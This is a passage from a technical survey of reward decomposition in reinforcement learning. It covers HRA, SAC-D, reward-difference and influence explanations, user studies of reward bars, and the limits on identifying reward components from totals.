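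Each component had a simple linear network that took the agent's position as input. At regular points in training, the researchers extracted the agent's current policy, calculated its true component values and measured the average gap between them and the learned values. The gap fell to nearly zero for decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA, and both found the best route. HRA's gap stayed large, and it never learned that route. SARSA's gap became this small even though exploration never fell below 10%, so the objection to SARSA, though correct in principle, made little difference in this task.

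HRA failed in much the same way as the agent with two prizes. In the square directly below the treasure, it moved right, hit the wall and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its gold head predicted that the agent could still collect gold after moving right, but not after taking the treasure, which would end the episode. The discount factor was 0.99, so delaying a treasure of 15 by one step lowers the treasure head's value by only 0.15. Any expected gold worth more than that is enough to keep the agent at the wall.

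In Lunar Lander, both consistent rules learned to land reliably, while HRA got steadily worse. It learned to crash, either by flying out of the frame or by toppling over. Just before one crash, its component values favored leaving the engines off because this would avoid penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. HRA also assigned huge positive values to components that can only be negative, such as the velocity penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these values to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Adam can push an estimate slightly above zero early in training, and the error grows as later targets build on that estimate.

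The comparison with exact values in Cliffworld is direct evidence that HRA's component values can be wrong for the policy it follows. However, these tests are small, covering one small tabular grid and one simulator, and HRA's good results in Ms. Pac-Man show that inconsistent values can still produce strong play.

### What a consistent head needs to see

Own-best values have the advantage of being easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits by training a network directly on correct values for 1,000 sample situations. The agent using the optimal total did far better than the one using own-best values when both had perfect values, but worse when both relied on the network's approximations. Splitting the own-best target into one output per fruit made it even easier to learn, though performance dropped sharply as the discount factor approached 1 and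 attractors appeared.

Values consistent with the agent's actual behavior require more information. The value of one fruit depends on when the agent will reach it, which depends on where all the other fruits and ghosts are. A head that receives only its own fruit's position cannot predict which action will have the highest summed value. Laroche and colleagues therefore have no convergence guarantee for the sum-best rule when heads receive only part of the state, although it converged in all their experiments.

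The researchers tested the rules in Pac-Boy, a maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. With own-best values and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 removed the attractors and gave nearly optimal play. The sum-best rule did about as well with a discount factor of 0.9. The random-policy target rarely cleared the maze because distant ghosts kept the agent away from the last fruits. Adding noise to the rewards hurt the agent with the 0.4 discount factor most, because at that setting a fruit several steps away has so little value that the noise hides it. The sum-best agent did better than this agent even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

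One compromise is to give each head a little information about what the agent is doing. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, which splits the value of a sequence of goals, uses a single estimator whose inputs are the state, the goal whose value it estimates and the goal the policy is pursuing. This keeps the input small, and the values still refer to the policy in use.

Consistent heads can also speed up learning if each one gets a suitable target. In *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024) used a task in which an agent must pick up a key at the first step to reach a treasure about 100 steps later. In between, four random distractors keep giving small rewards. Every version of their agent had one value estimate per component, each for the policy the agent actually followed. The versions differed in how much each target relied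 on the rewards the agent went on to receive rather than on the current estimate for the next state.

When all components shared one setting, the agent missed the treasure in between 1,881 and 2,688 of 5,000 episodes on average. Ramesh and colleagues then set the reliance separately for each component, according to how predictable it was. The treasure head could then learn from the whole episode without picking up noise from the distractors, and the misses fell to 669. Random exploration alone would cause about that many misses if it declined evenly over the first 500 episodes as planned. Splitting the value into components did not solve the task by itself, but it made the separate settings possible.

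### Separate values in an actor-critic agent

For robots with continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues instead get consistent values by using actor-critic methods. In many of these methods, the critic already evaluates the current policy, so they only need to give it one output per component, train each output on that component's reward, and add the outputs together to improve the policy. Every output is trained using the same next action, drawn from the current policy, even when the experience comes from an older one.

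They applied this recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control, and called the result SAC-D. SAC also rewards the policy for its *entropy*, the randomness of its actions, to keep the agent from settling on one behavior too early. SAC-D treats this bonus as an extra component with its own head, so the values add up to what the agent maximizes, which differs slightly from the designer's reward.

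SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because an agent that chooses actions with high estimated values will favor actions whose values are overestimated. SAC-D compares the sums of the critics' component values and uses all the values from the critic with the lower sum. Suppose one critic predicts 10 for progress and −6 for crashes, a sum of 4, and the other predicts 7 and −2, a sum of 5. SAC-D uses 10 and −6. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would underestimate the total, because 7 and −6 add up to 1, which is lower than either critic's sum.

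The heads also share a network, so an update that improves one can harm another. MacGlashan and colleagues' full version uses conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. At each step, CAGrad reweights the heads' updates to make the smallest gain among the heads as large as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to heads with very large errors.

They compared these versions with SAC on eight simulated tasks, using SAC's published settings without further tuning. The naive version, with separate minimums and no CAGrad, did clearly worse than SAC. The full version did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more, and it did much better on a two-legged walker that has to cross obstacles. On that walker, the full version was also slower, completing 26 training steps per second, compared with 142 for SAC-D without CAGrad and 174 for SAC.

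Without CAGrad, SAC-D failed badly on one task, the four-legged Ant. The ant rarely falls, so the critic has few examples of an episode ending early, and each one produces a large error. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC is less affected because lost progress and saved control costs partly cancel in the total. HRA's separate losses helped in the fruit task because they exposed errors that would otherwise cancel, but here the same exposure destabilized training. When the researchers removed early endings from the task, SAC-D and SAC performed about equally.

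Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) depart from SAC-D's design in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*. They trained robot arms with a "task" head and a "grasp" head that both evaluate the current policy. They take the minimum separately for each head and add the gripper policy's entropy bonus to the task head, so the task value covers more than its label suggests. The grasp label is even less straightforward. Its reward is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ plus a penalty for switching the gripper, where $\Phi$ measures how firmly the gripper holds something. Over an episode, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $-\Phi(s)$, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, apart from the switching penalty and a small term at the end. An accurate grasp head would therefore give its lowest values when the robot already has a firm grip.

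The method still outperformed an earlier one. Out of 20 attempts per task, it succeeded 16 times with a tennis ball, 18 with a banana and 11 with a metal pot, compared with 12, 12 and 0 for the earlier method. In a simulated task with blocks, it succeeded 19 times and the earlier method succeeded 5 times. Li and colleagues also changed how the arm and gripper learn together, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from splitting the critic.

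### Using the values to find faults

When component values are consistent with the agent's policy, as in SAC-D, a mismatch between what a head predicts and what the agent then receives points to a fault in the estimate. In HRA such a mismatch is normal, because the head's values are for a different policy.

The clearest case is Lunar Lander, where the agent's input lacked the time since the craft came to rest. MacGlashan and colleagues recorded 2,000 flights under a fixed policy and trained two predictors of the landing return, one with this input and one without it. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns rose from 0.52 to 0.996. Since the agent could already land without the input, its score would not have revealed the problem.

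The sign of a value offers an even cheaper check. SAC-D's crash values drifted around zero once the agent had learned to land, most visibly when the researchers kept only the latest 20,000 steps of experience. They fixed this by capping the training target at zero,

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big),$$

and adding a penalty for any positive prediction. The values became easier to read, but the agent did not land any better. A cap like this guarantees only the sign: a head that always predicted zero would satisfy it and say nothing about crashes.

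Component values can also show why an agent is not learning. The obstacle walker spent much of its early training standing still. Its predictions for forward progress were close to zero, and the penalty for falling had more effect on its actions than the reward for moving, according to the influence measure explained in the next section. An untrained walker falls far more often than it walks, so it first learns to avoid moving. MacGlashan and colleagues cut the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to about 1 during training. Over ten runs, the walkers made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 training steps. SAC-D eventually learned to walk without this schedule, but took longer.

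Such a schedule is easy to apply because the weights sit outside the component values, so a new weight changes the sum immediately, without retraining any head. But MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the values describe only the agent's current policy. In the example with two prizes, doubling the weight of gold makes it worth 20, and the sum-best values correctly show that taking it now beats taking the treasure. Waiting is still valued at 13.5, all of it from treasure, because the values describe an agent that will take the treasure next. After retraining, the agent would take the gold, and waiting would be worth 18, all of it from gold.

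## How much a component contributes to a decision

The agent chooses by comparing actions, so a component's contribution to a decision depends on how much its value changes from one action to another. A component's value can therefore be accurate but a poor guide to why the agent acted, as the large delivery value was in the cup example.

### Differences between two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues define the *reward-difference explanation* for preferring action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ as the list of differences

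$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a_1)-Q_i(s,a_2),$$

one for each component, with the weights already included in the values. A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for $a_2$. The differences add up to the margin by which $a_1$ wins, and a bar chart can show them side by side.

For the robot with the cup, the bars depend heavily on the alternative used for comparison. Standing still forever gives a reward of −0.1 per step, a discounted total of −1, and no other reward.

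| Component | Careful minus hurried | Careful minus standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | −1.78 | +4.78 |
| Spill | +3.24 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| **Margin** | **+1.30** | **+5.21** |

The careful route's only advantage over hurrying is that it avoids a spill. Delivery accounts for most of its advantage over standing still, and the spill component makes no difference. Both comparisons are correct, but the first explains why the agent moves slowly and the second explains why it moves at all. A chart of component contributions is therefore ambiguous unless it identifies the comparison action.

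If an agent sums its heads' values and takes the action with the highest total, the differences between actions in each head's values exactly explain its choice, even when those values predict returns poorly. This was true of the HRA agent that crashed its lander. The connection between values and choices is weaker in an actor-critic agent, where the critic only helps to train the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that it is weaker still when a method improves the policy using the returns the agent received instead of learned action values.

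### A short list of reasons

A chart with 20 bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues propose the *minimal sufficient explanation*. It keeps only the advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages, and the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. For example, if five components have differences of +5, +4, +1, −6 and −1, for a margin of 3, the explanation keeps +5 and +4, which together outweigh the total disadvantage of 7. It also keeps −6, because neither +5 nor +4 alone would outweigh it.

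The *disadvantage* is the total size of the negative differences, 6 + 1 = 7. The positive set is the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than 7. The 5 alone is too small, but 5 + 4 = 9 is enough, so the positive set is {5, 4}. Adding positive differences from the largest down always finds such a set.

The negative set shows why both members of the positive set are needed. Take the positive set without its smallest member, which leaves the *just-insufficient advantage*:

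$$v=\sum_{i\in M^+}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in M^+}\Delta_i = 9-4 = 5,$$

where $M^+$ is the positive set. Then find the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than 5. The 6 is enough by itself, so the negative set is {6}. The explanation is now "5 and 4 against 6", and the reader can ignore the two small differences.

An earlier method by Khan, Poupart and Black used the worst possible value for every reason it left out, which led to longer lists. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted. If every difference is positive, they leave both sets empty, since the chosen action is better in every respect. In the comparison with standing still, empty sets would hide that delivery matters far more than energy.

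### Is the largest bar the reason?

In the example with five components, the largest bar is the −6, which counts against the chosen action. The largest advantage is a better candidate for the reason the action was chosen, and removing components can test this. Removing component $i$ reduces the margin by $\Delta_i$, so the preference reverses exactly when $\Delta_i$ is greater than the margin. With a margin of 3, removing either the 5 or the 4 reverses the preference, while removing the 1 does not.

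The largest advantage can fail this test when components are redundant. With differences of +5, +4 and −2, the margin is 7, so removing any single component leaves the preference unchanged. The positive set in the minimal sufficient explanation is {5}, although the 4 would also have been enough. This set is enough to justify the choice, but the choice may not depend on it, so someone who concludes that "the agent acted because of the first component" would wrongly expect the agent to choose differently without that component.

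Redundancy is likely in Lunar Lander, where a fast, tilted descent loses shaping reward and can also end in a crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared firing the main engine with doing nothing in a state near the landing pad. They expected crash prevention to matter most, but the explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad. They found a similar pattern at other decision points and concluded that shaping almost entirely governed the agent's decisions.

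This conclusion holds for a single choice, but the crash penalty may still be important to the policy. An action value assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy at the next step, and a competent pilot can usually recover from one idle step. The two actions may therefore have nearly equal crash values, while the difference in speed appears immediately.

A component can be the reason for a choice even when its value is zero for every option. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and can reach its goal by a left corridor in five steps or a right corridor in six. The right corridor would take four steps if the robot drove through a vase, but it would lose 10 points for breaking the vase, so it has learned to go around. The vase component is therefore zero for both corridors, and removing it from the current values leaves the left corridor ahead, −5 to −6. If the robot learned again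 without the penalty, it would drive through the vase, and the right corridor would be better, −4 to −5.

### Influence over continuous actions

A robot that sets motor torques has no short list of alternatives to compare. For such agents, MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's *influence*. Ideally, this is the distance between the best action for the full reward and the best action for the reward without that component, each under its own optimal policy:

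$$I_i^*(s)=\lVert \pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg i}(s)\rVert.$$

The symbol $\neg i$ means "without component $i$". This measure would detect the vase, but computing it requires training another agent for each component. MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. They keep the current component values and look at how one round of policy improvement would change without component $i$. They then replace the full improvement with a small step of size $\lambda$ in the direction in which the value rises fastest:

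$$I_i=\lambda\lVert\nabla_a Q-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}\rVert=\lambda\lVert w_i\nabla_a Q_i\rVert.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a$ measures how quickly a value changes with the action. The second equality holds because $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_iQ_i$. The formula thus measures how steep a component's value is around the chosen action, not how large that value is. Dividing this measure by its sum over all components gives the *fractional influence*.

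Suppose the robot with the cup can choose any speed $u$ from 0 to 1. Staying upright is worth 50 at every speed, delivery is worth $10-(1-u)^2$, and spill is worth $-9u^2$. The total is highest at $u=0.1$.

| Component | Value at 0.1 | Best speed without it | Slope at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 50 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Delivery | 9.19 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Spill | −0.09 | 1 | −1.8 |

The "upright" component has by far the largest value but no influence on the robot's choice of speed, because the robot receives it at any speed. The "spill" component has a value close to zero, but without it the robot would go at full speed. Removing "delivery" changes the best speed by only 0.1, because "spill" outweighs it.

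The slopes give a different result, with delivery and spill each having half of the influence. MacGlashan and colleagues use a drawing of a similar case to show that an outweighed component has low influence. That is true when influence is measured by the shift in the best action, but at the peak of a smooth total the slopes must cancel, so no component can have more than half of the fractional influence. A larger share means the action is not at such a peak, perhaps because training is unfinished or a motor is at its limit.

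MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence during one run of a trained Bipedal Walker on the obstacle course. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points. At the first, the walker was in danger of falling into a pit, and the forward reward became dominant again once the walker had steadied itself. After the second, the walker could get no farther, and the falling penalty remained dominant. Its policy favored standing over falling, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest it might need more exploration if the obstacle was passable.

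For Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged the influence over ten training runs. The landing reward had little influence early on, when it was still rare. The crash penalty had a large influence at first that later declined, which suggests that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. Several other components never had much influence, but the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed remained influential throughout. The researchers saw this as a sign that the agent might rely too much on shaping, in line with the earlier bar charts. However, both methods test a change to one action under the existing policy, so they can miss a penalty that the policy has already learned to avoid.

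### New weights on old values

Changing a component's weight has the same limitation as removing it. The old values still describe an agent that follows its old policy, as in the gold and treasure example.

In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of players' actions from 95 Japanese league matches, using separate components for shots, possessions that end without a shot, and time with the ball in the attacking third. An analyst can change the components' weights and immediately see a new ranking of passes and runs. But the values are based on what players did next in those matches, so a higher weight on shots does not show how a team would play if it cared more about shooting. Ide and colleagues describe the reweighting as a sensitivity analysis of fixed values.

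### What people learn from the bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested component displays on 124 people with no AI training. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decisions. One group of participants saw only the game. The other three groups also saw reward bars for each action, saliency maps (heat maps of the objects that most affected the agent's values), or both. Participants predicted each attack before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of basic facts about the agent.

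The group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005), but the groups with only one display did not. When the researchers combined the groups, people with bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012), while saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086).

The bars also showed a fault in the agent. It predicted large losses from damaging its own side, although it attacked friendly units only when it had no other choice. It had learned with SARSA, so its values reflected the random attacks it made while exploring. Only eight people noticed the fault, about one in eight of those who could have, and all eight had seen the bars.

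Predictions improved much less clearly. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and on three of those decisions the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. The bars seemed to help when there was an enemy tank on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and none of its six components rewarded destroying one. In the hardest of these cases, only 19 people predicted correctly. Thirteen of them (68%) had seen the bars, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance, since about half of all participants had seen bars.

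The displays also took effort to use. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

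Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clearer benefit with a different task. They asked people which of two components an agent gave more weight to, or whether it weighted them equally. After screening, 127 people judged four highway-driving agents and 159 judged three Ms. Pac-Man agents. Half of the conditions showed moments picked at random from the agent's play, and the other half showed moments where the choice of action mattered most. In each half, some people watched short videos and others saw still images with reward bars.

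The bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. Choosing decisive moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped with two agents whose priorities were hard to tell apart:

| Display | Fast driver, correct | Ghost hunter, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Videos, decisive moments | 26% | 30% |
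| Bars, random moments | 44% | 20% |
| Bars, decisive moments | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did no better than chance on the ghost hunter, even with bars.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars. Asking about an agent's priorities is close to asking which bar is tallest. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' values, which the bars show. Participants in that game saw bars only for the chosen action, so they could not compare actions. The agents used HRA, whose values do not forecast what the agent will collect. The study is good evidence that people can read priorities from bars, but it did not test whether they can predict behavior.

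In the highway task, people's confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every condition, even though their accuracy differed. In Ms. Pac-Man, people rated the bars and the videos of decisive moments similarly, although the bars led to more correct answers.

Reward bars also don't show what the agent would do after the alternative action. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) showed people the agent's chosen behavior next to what would follow from a different action. People understood the agents' preferences significantly better with both this comparison and reward bars than with either alone.

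The bars also don't show when each reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a spill value of −3.24 could mean a loss of 3.24 now or a loss of 4 two steps later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits each component's value into the amount expected at each future step, up to a fixed number of steps, $H$, so two actions can be compared step by step. For a component whose reward at each step is between −1 and 1, the part left out is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in size, or about 0.15 for 40 steps and the same discount factor.

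*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar display on people, though it split the total reward by time, not by component. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one each to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive and lose a life as quickly as possible. Then 100 participants tried to identify an agent's goal from each of four kinds of explanation, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

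Text and a chart showing the rewards expected over the next 40 steps led to 34.9% correct answers, compared with 53.0% for a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. Most of the reward display's advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

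Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the reward display, people who felt "very confident" were right 35.5% of the time, while the few answers marked "very unconfident" were right 56.2% of the time. People also rated this display lowest of the four for understanding, although it came second in accuracy. They rated a plain description of the agent's next action much higher, but were right only 28.7% of the time with it.

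## Why the total does not determine its parts

A network that learns reward components from the total alone has no simulator code specifying how much of the total belongs to each component. Many different sets of components add up to the same total, and reward bars drawn from two of these sets can support opposite explanations of the same action.

### Changes that cancel

Take two components, with their weights already included, and any function $d$ of the state and action. Then

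$$R_1+R_2=(R_1+d)+(R_2-d).$$

An *offsetting change* adds $d$ to one component and subtracts it from another. With more components, the changes $d_1,\dots,d_m$ offset each other if they add up to zero for every state and action. In the hurried run with the cup, the total reward at the step with the spill is −4.1. The spill component could be −4 and the energy component −0.1, but −1 and −3.1 or +20 and −24.1 would give the same total.

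Since the total is the same at every step, every return is the same, and so are the total action values and the optimal policies. A network trained to predict the total has the loss

$$\Big(R(s,a)-\sum_i \hat R_i(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat R_i$ is the output of reward head $i$. This loss depends only on the sum of the heads, so no amount of data on the total can favor one split over another. Training still ends with some particular split, but what selects it is the network's structure and random starting weights, or an extra training objective that favors a certain kind of split.

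Many different sets of components can add up to the same total reward. In a task with 100 states and five actions, three components have 1,500 values between them. The total fixes only their sum for each of the 500 state-action pairs, which leaves 1,000 values free. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give two examples from what they call an "endless array" of decompositions. One splits the total equally among the components, and the other assigns all of it to one component and zero to the rest.

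Both decompositions are useless as explanations, but either would stop the HRA agent from waiting forever between the gold and the treasure, because each head's own best action would also be best for the total. Changes to the components that cancel in the sum can therefore alter what an HRA agent does, even though they never alter which policy is optimal.

### Limiting what each component can depend on

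The split becomes much less arbitrary if each component can depend only on certain inputs. Suppose the robot with the cup also carries a toolbox. Spill depends on how full the cup is and on the robot's speed, while energy depends on the weight of the toolbox and on the speed. In general,

$$R(x,y,z)=f(x,z)+g(y,z),$$

where $x$ is the fullness of the cup, $y$ is the weight of the toolbox and $z$ is the speed, which both components share.

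For each value of $z$, we can draw a graph with a dot for every value of $x$ and a dot for every value of $y$. A line joins an $x$ dot to a $y$ dot if the data contain that pair with that $z$. The graph is *connected* if one can get from any dot to any other along the lines. If the graph is connected for every $z$, the data determine $f$ and $g$ up to a function $h(z)$ that can be added to one and subtracted from the other.

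To prove this, suppose that $f'$ and $g'$ fit the data as well as $f$ and $g$ do. Hold $z$ fixed and write $a(x)=f'(x,z)-f(x,z)$ and $b(y)=g'(y,z)-g(y,z)$. Both pairs have the same sum wherever there is a line, so

$$a(x)+b(y)=0$$

for every observed pair. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have a line to the same $y$, then $a(x_1)=-b(y)=a(x_2)$. Repeating this step along a path shows that $a$ has the same value at every $x$ the path reaches, and in a connected graph that means every $x$. Call this value $h(z)$. Then $b=-h(z)$ at every $y$, so

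$$f'(x,z)=f(x,z)+h(z),\qquad g'(y,z)=g(y,z)-h(z).$$

Conversely, any choice of $h$ gives a pair that fits, because it cancels in the sum.

Here are some total rewards at high speed:

| | Light toolbox | Heavy toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Half-full cup | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Full cup | −4.1 | not observed |

The three observed pairs form a connected graph. With the light toolbox, filling the cup lowers the total by 3, and this difference must come from spill. With the half-full cup, switching to the heavier toolbox lowers the total by 0.2, and this difference must come from energy. The missing total is therefore −4.3, whatever $h$ is.

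The engineer can't tell from the data whether the −1.1 consists of −1 for spill and −0.1 for energy or of −0.6 and −0.5. An empty cup can't spill, so a trial with an empty cup and a light toolbox would reveal the energy component. But $h$ can differ from one speed to another, so the engineer needs such a trial at every speed.

Economists use the same mathematics to divide wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. In their graph, a line connects each worker to every firm that has employed them. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) proves that if the graph is connected, the least-squares estimates are unique once the analyst fixes one overall level by convention. If the graph has several disconnected pieces, the analyst must fix a level for each piece.

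The result depends on keeping $x$ out of $g$ and $y$ out of $f$. If both components take the whole state and the action as input, all of those variables belong to $z$, and $h$ can be any function of the state and action. Restricting inputs is compatible with the earlier finding that consistent value heads may need the full state, because a designer can restrict only the reward heads, which predict only immediate rewards, and give the value heads the full state.

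A network may also have to discover the inputs itself. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study this harder problem for images, not rewards, in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their network summarizes an image in a few numbers, divides the numbers into groups, generates one picture from each group and adds the pictures together. They prove that each learned picture matches one true part of the scene, up to constants that cancel in the sum. The network may number the parts in a different order and describe each part's position on a different scale. The proof requires the true parts to be sufficiently nonlinear and the positions in the training data to form one connected region.

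In one experiment, the training images showed two balls at various heights, but never both in the upper half. The heights inferred by the additive network had an average rank correlation of 0.915 with the true heights, compared with 0.706 for a network without the additive structure. The additive network could also generate images with both balls in the upper half, much as the missing total can be worked out from the table above. It did worse when Lachapelle and colleagues used training positions that formed separate regions.

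### When two things always vary together

Suppose the robot carries the heavy toolbox only when the cup is full. The data then contain −1.1 for half-full and light, and −4.3 for full and heavy. The graph has two separate pieces, so the difference of 3.2 can go to either component:

| | Spill, half-full | Spill, full | Energy, light | Energy, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True components | −1 | −4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
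| All to spill | −1 | −4.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| All to energy | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

All three rows fit perfectly, but their predictions for a full cup with a light toolbox differ (−4.1, −4.3 and −1.1). One accurate trial with that missing combination would help distinguish them, but more trials of the same two kinds would not, no matter how many were run.

If that trial is noisy, the split remains uncertain, because the estimated cost of filling the cup depends on that single measurement. Its error stays about as large as the noise in that measurement, however many trials of the other two kinds there are. A connected graph can still have such a bottleneck. Jochmans and Weidner found that a network of elementary school teachers in North Carolina was very weakly connected. In a simple model of these data, the usual formula underestimated the standard errors of teachers' effects by about 40%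 on average.

A bottleneck in the graph can even change the sign of an estimated covariance. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (He and Robin, 2026) analyzes French wage data. Ordinary least squares produced a negative covariance between worker effects and firm effects, which would mean that workers with high wage effects tended to work at firms with low ones. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large estimates, made the covariance positive. The penalty produces a unique answer even when the graph of workers and firms is disconnected, but it does so by biasing the estimates. A similar penalty on a reward network's weights would favor some splits over others without providing evidence about which one is true.

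### Terms that depend on both inputs

Some rewards don't divide into a part for $x$ and a part for $y$. Suppose now that the robot spills only if the cup is full and it moves fast, and that this costs 4. The penalty is an *interaction*, because the effect of speed depends on how full the cup is. A more general form adds a term for it:

$$R(x,y)=f_0+f_1(x)+f_2(y)+f_3(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is fullness, $y$ is speed and $f_0$ is a constant. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are called *main effects*.

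This form fits any reward, but the total again does not determine the components, because $f_3$ can absorb any part of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The natural description of the example is a penalty of 4 for a full cup at high speed. An equally accurate description is a penalty of 4 for a full cup, another 4 for high speed, and a refund of 4 if at least one of the two applies. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives four such descriptions of a single function, with interactions that look like "and", "or" and "exclusive or".

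One recommended convention, the *functional ANOVA* (from "analysis of variance"), makes each main effect average to zero and makes the interaction average to zero over $x$ for every fixed $y$ and over $y$ for every fixed $x$. The interaction then contains only what the main effects cannot express. For a table of values, one can find this form by subtracting each row's average from the interaction and adding it to the matching main effect, then doing the same for the columns, and repeating until all the row and column averages are zero.

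If all four combinations are equally common, the robot's penalty becomes:

| | Constant | Fullness | Speed | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, fast | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Full, slow | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Half-full, fast | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Half-full, slow | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Fullness and speed now have equal main effects, each making a difference of 2, but this depends on how common each combination is. If the cup is full with probability $p$ and the robot moves fast with probability $q$, independently, the main effect of a full cup is $-4q$ compared with a half-full one, and the main effect of high speed is $-4p$ compared with low speed. If the cup is full 90% of the time and the robot moves fast 10% of the time, fullness makes a difference of 0.4 and speed makes a difference of 3.6.

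In control tasks, the agent's policy helps determine these probabilities. As the robot learns to slow down, $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the main effect of a full cup shrinks from −2 to −0.4, even though the reward function stays the same. A main effect can also change sign. Suppose moving fast gains 1 with a half-full cup and loses 3 with a full one. The main effect of speed is then −1 if half the cups are full, but +0.6 if one in ten is full.

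Lengerich and colleagues found large effects of this kind in real data. They trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the strength of the model's main effects varied significantly with the distribution they assumed. In a model of house prices, without the convention, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. The convention corrected this by moving the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco to the right terms.

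The convention is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't recover labeled components. It splits a reward up by input variable, so it breaks the single event "spill" into a constant, two main effects and an interaction. It also gives a unique answer only if the inputs vary separately enough. If every full cup comes with a heavy toolbox, a convention for interactions doesn't separate the effect of the cup from the effect of the toolbox.

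### Data that contain only returns

Sometimes the data do not even include the total reward at each step. A person watching the robot might give each run a single score at the end. If someone has also counted the events in each run, the problem becomes a regression. Let $N_{kj}$ be the number of times event $j$ happened in run $k$, and let $c_j$ be the unknown reward per event. Ignoring discounting, the returns are

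$$G_k=\sum_j N_{kj}c_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad G=Nc.$$

With discounting, each event counts for less the later it happens. Two sets of rewards $c$ and $c'$ give the same returns exactly when $N(c-c')=0$. The data therefore determine every $c_j$ if and only if the columns of $N$ are *linearly independent*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

With the cup robot's original rewards (10 per delivery, −4 per spill and −0.1 per step), three runs give these returns:

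| Run | Deliveries | Spills | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Hurried | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Reckless | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

There are three runs and three unknowns, but the columns are dependent because the number of steps is always eight times the number of deliveries minus three times the number of spills. Rewards of 2 for a delivery, −1 for a spill and *plus* 0.9 for a step give exactly the same returns, but they imply that the robot should take as long as possible.

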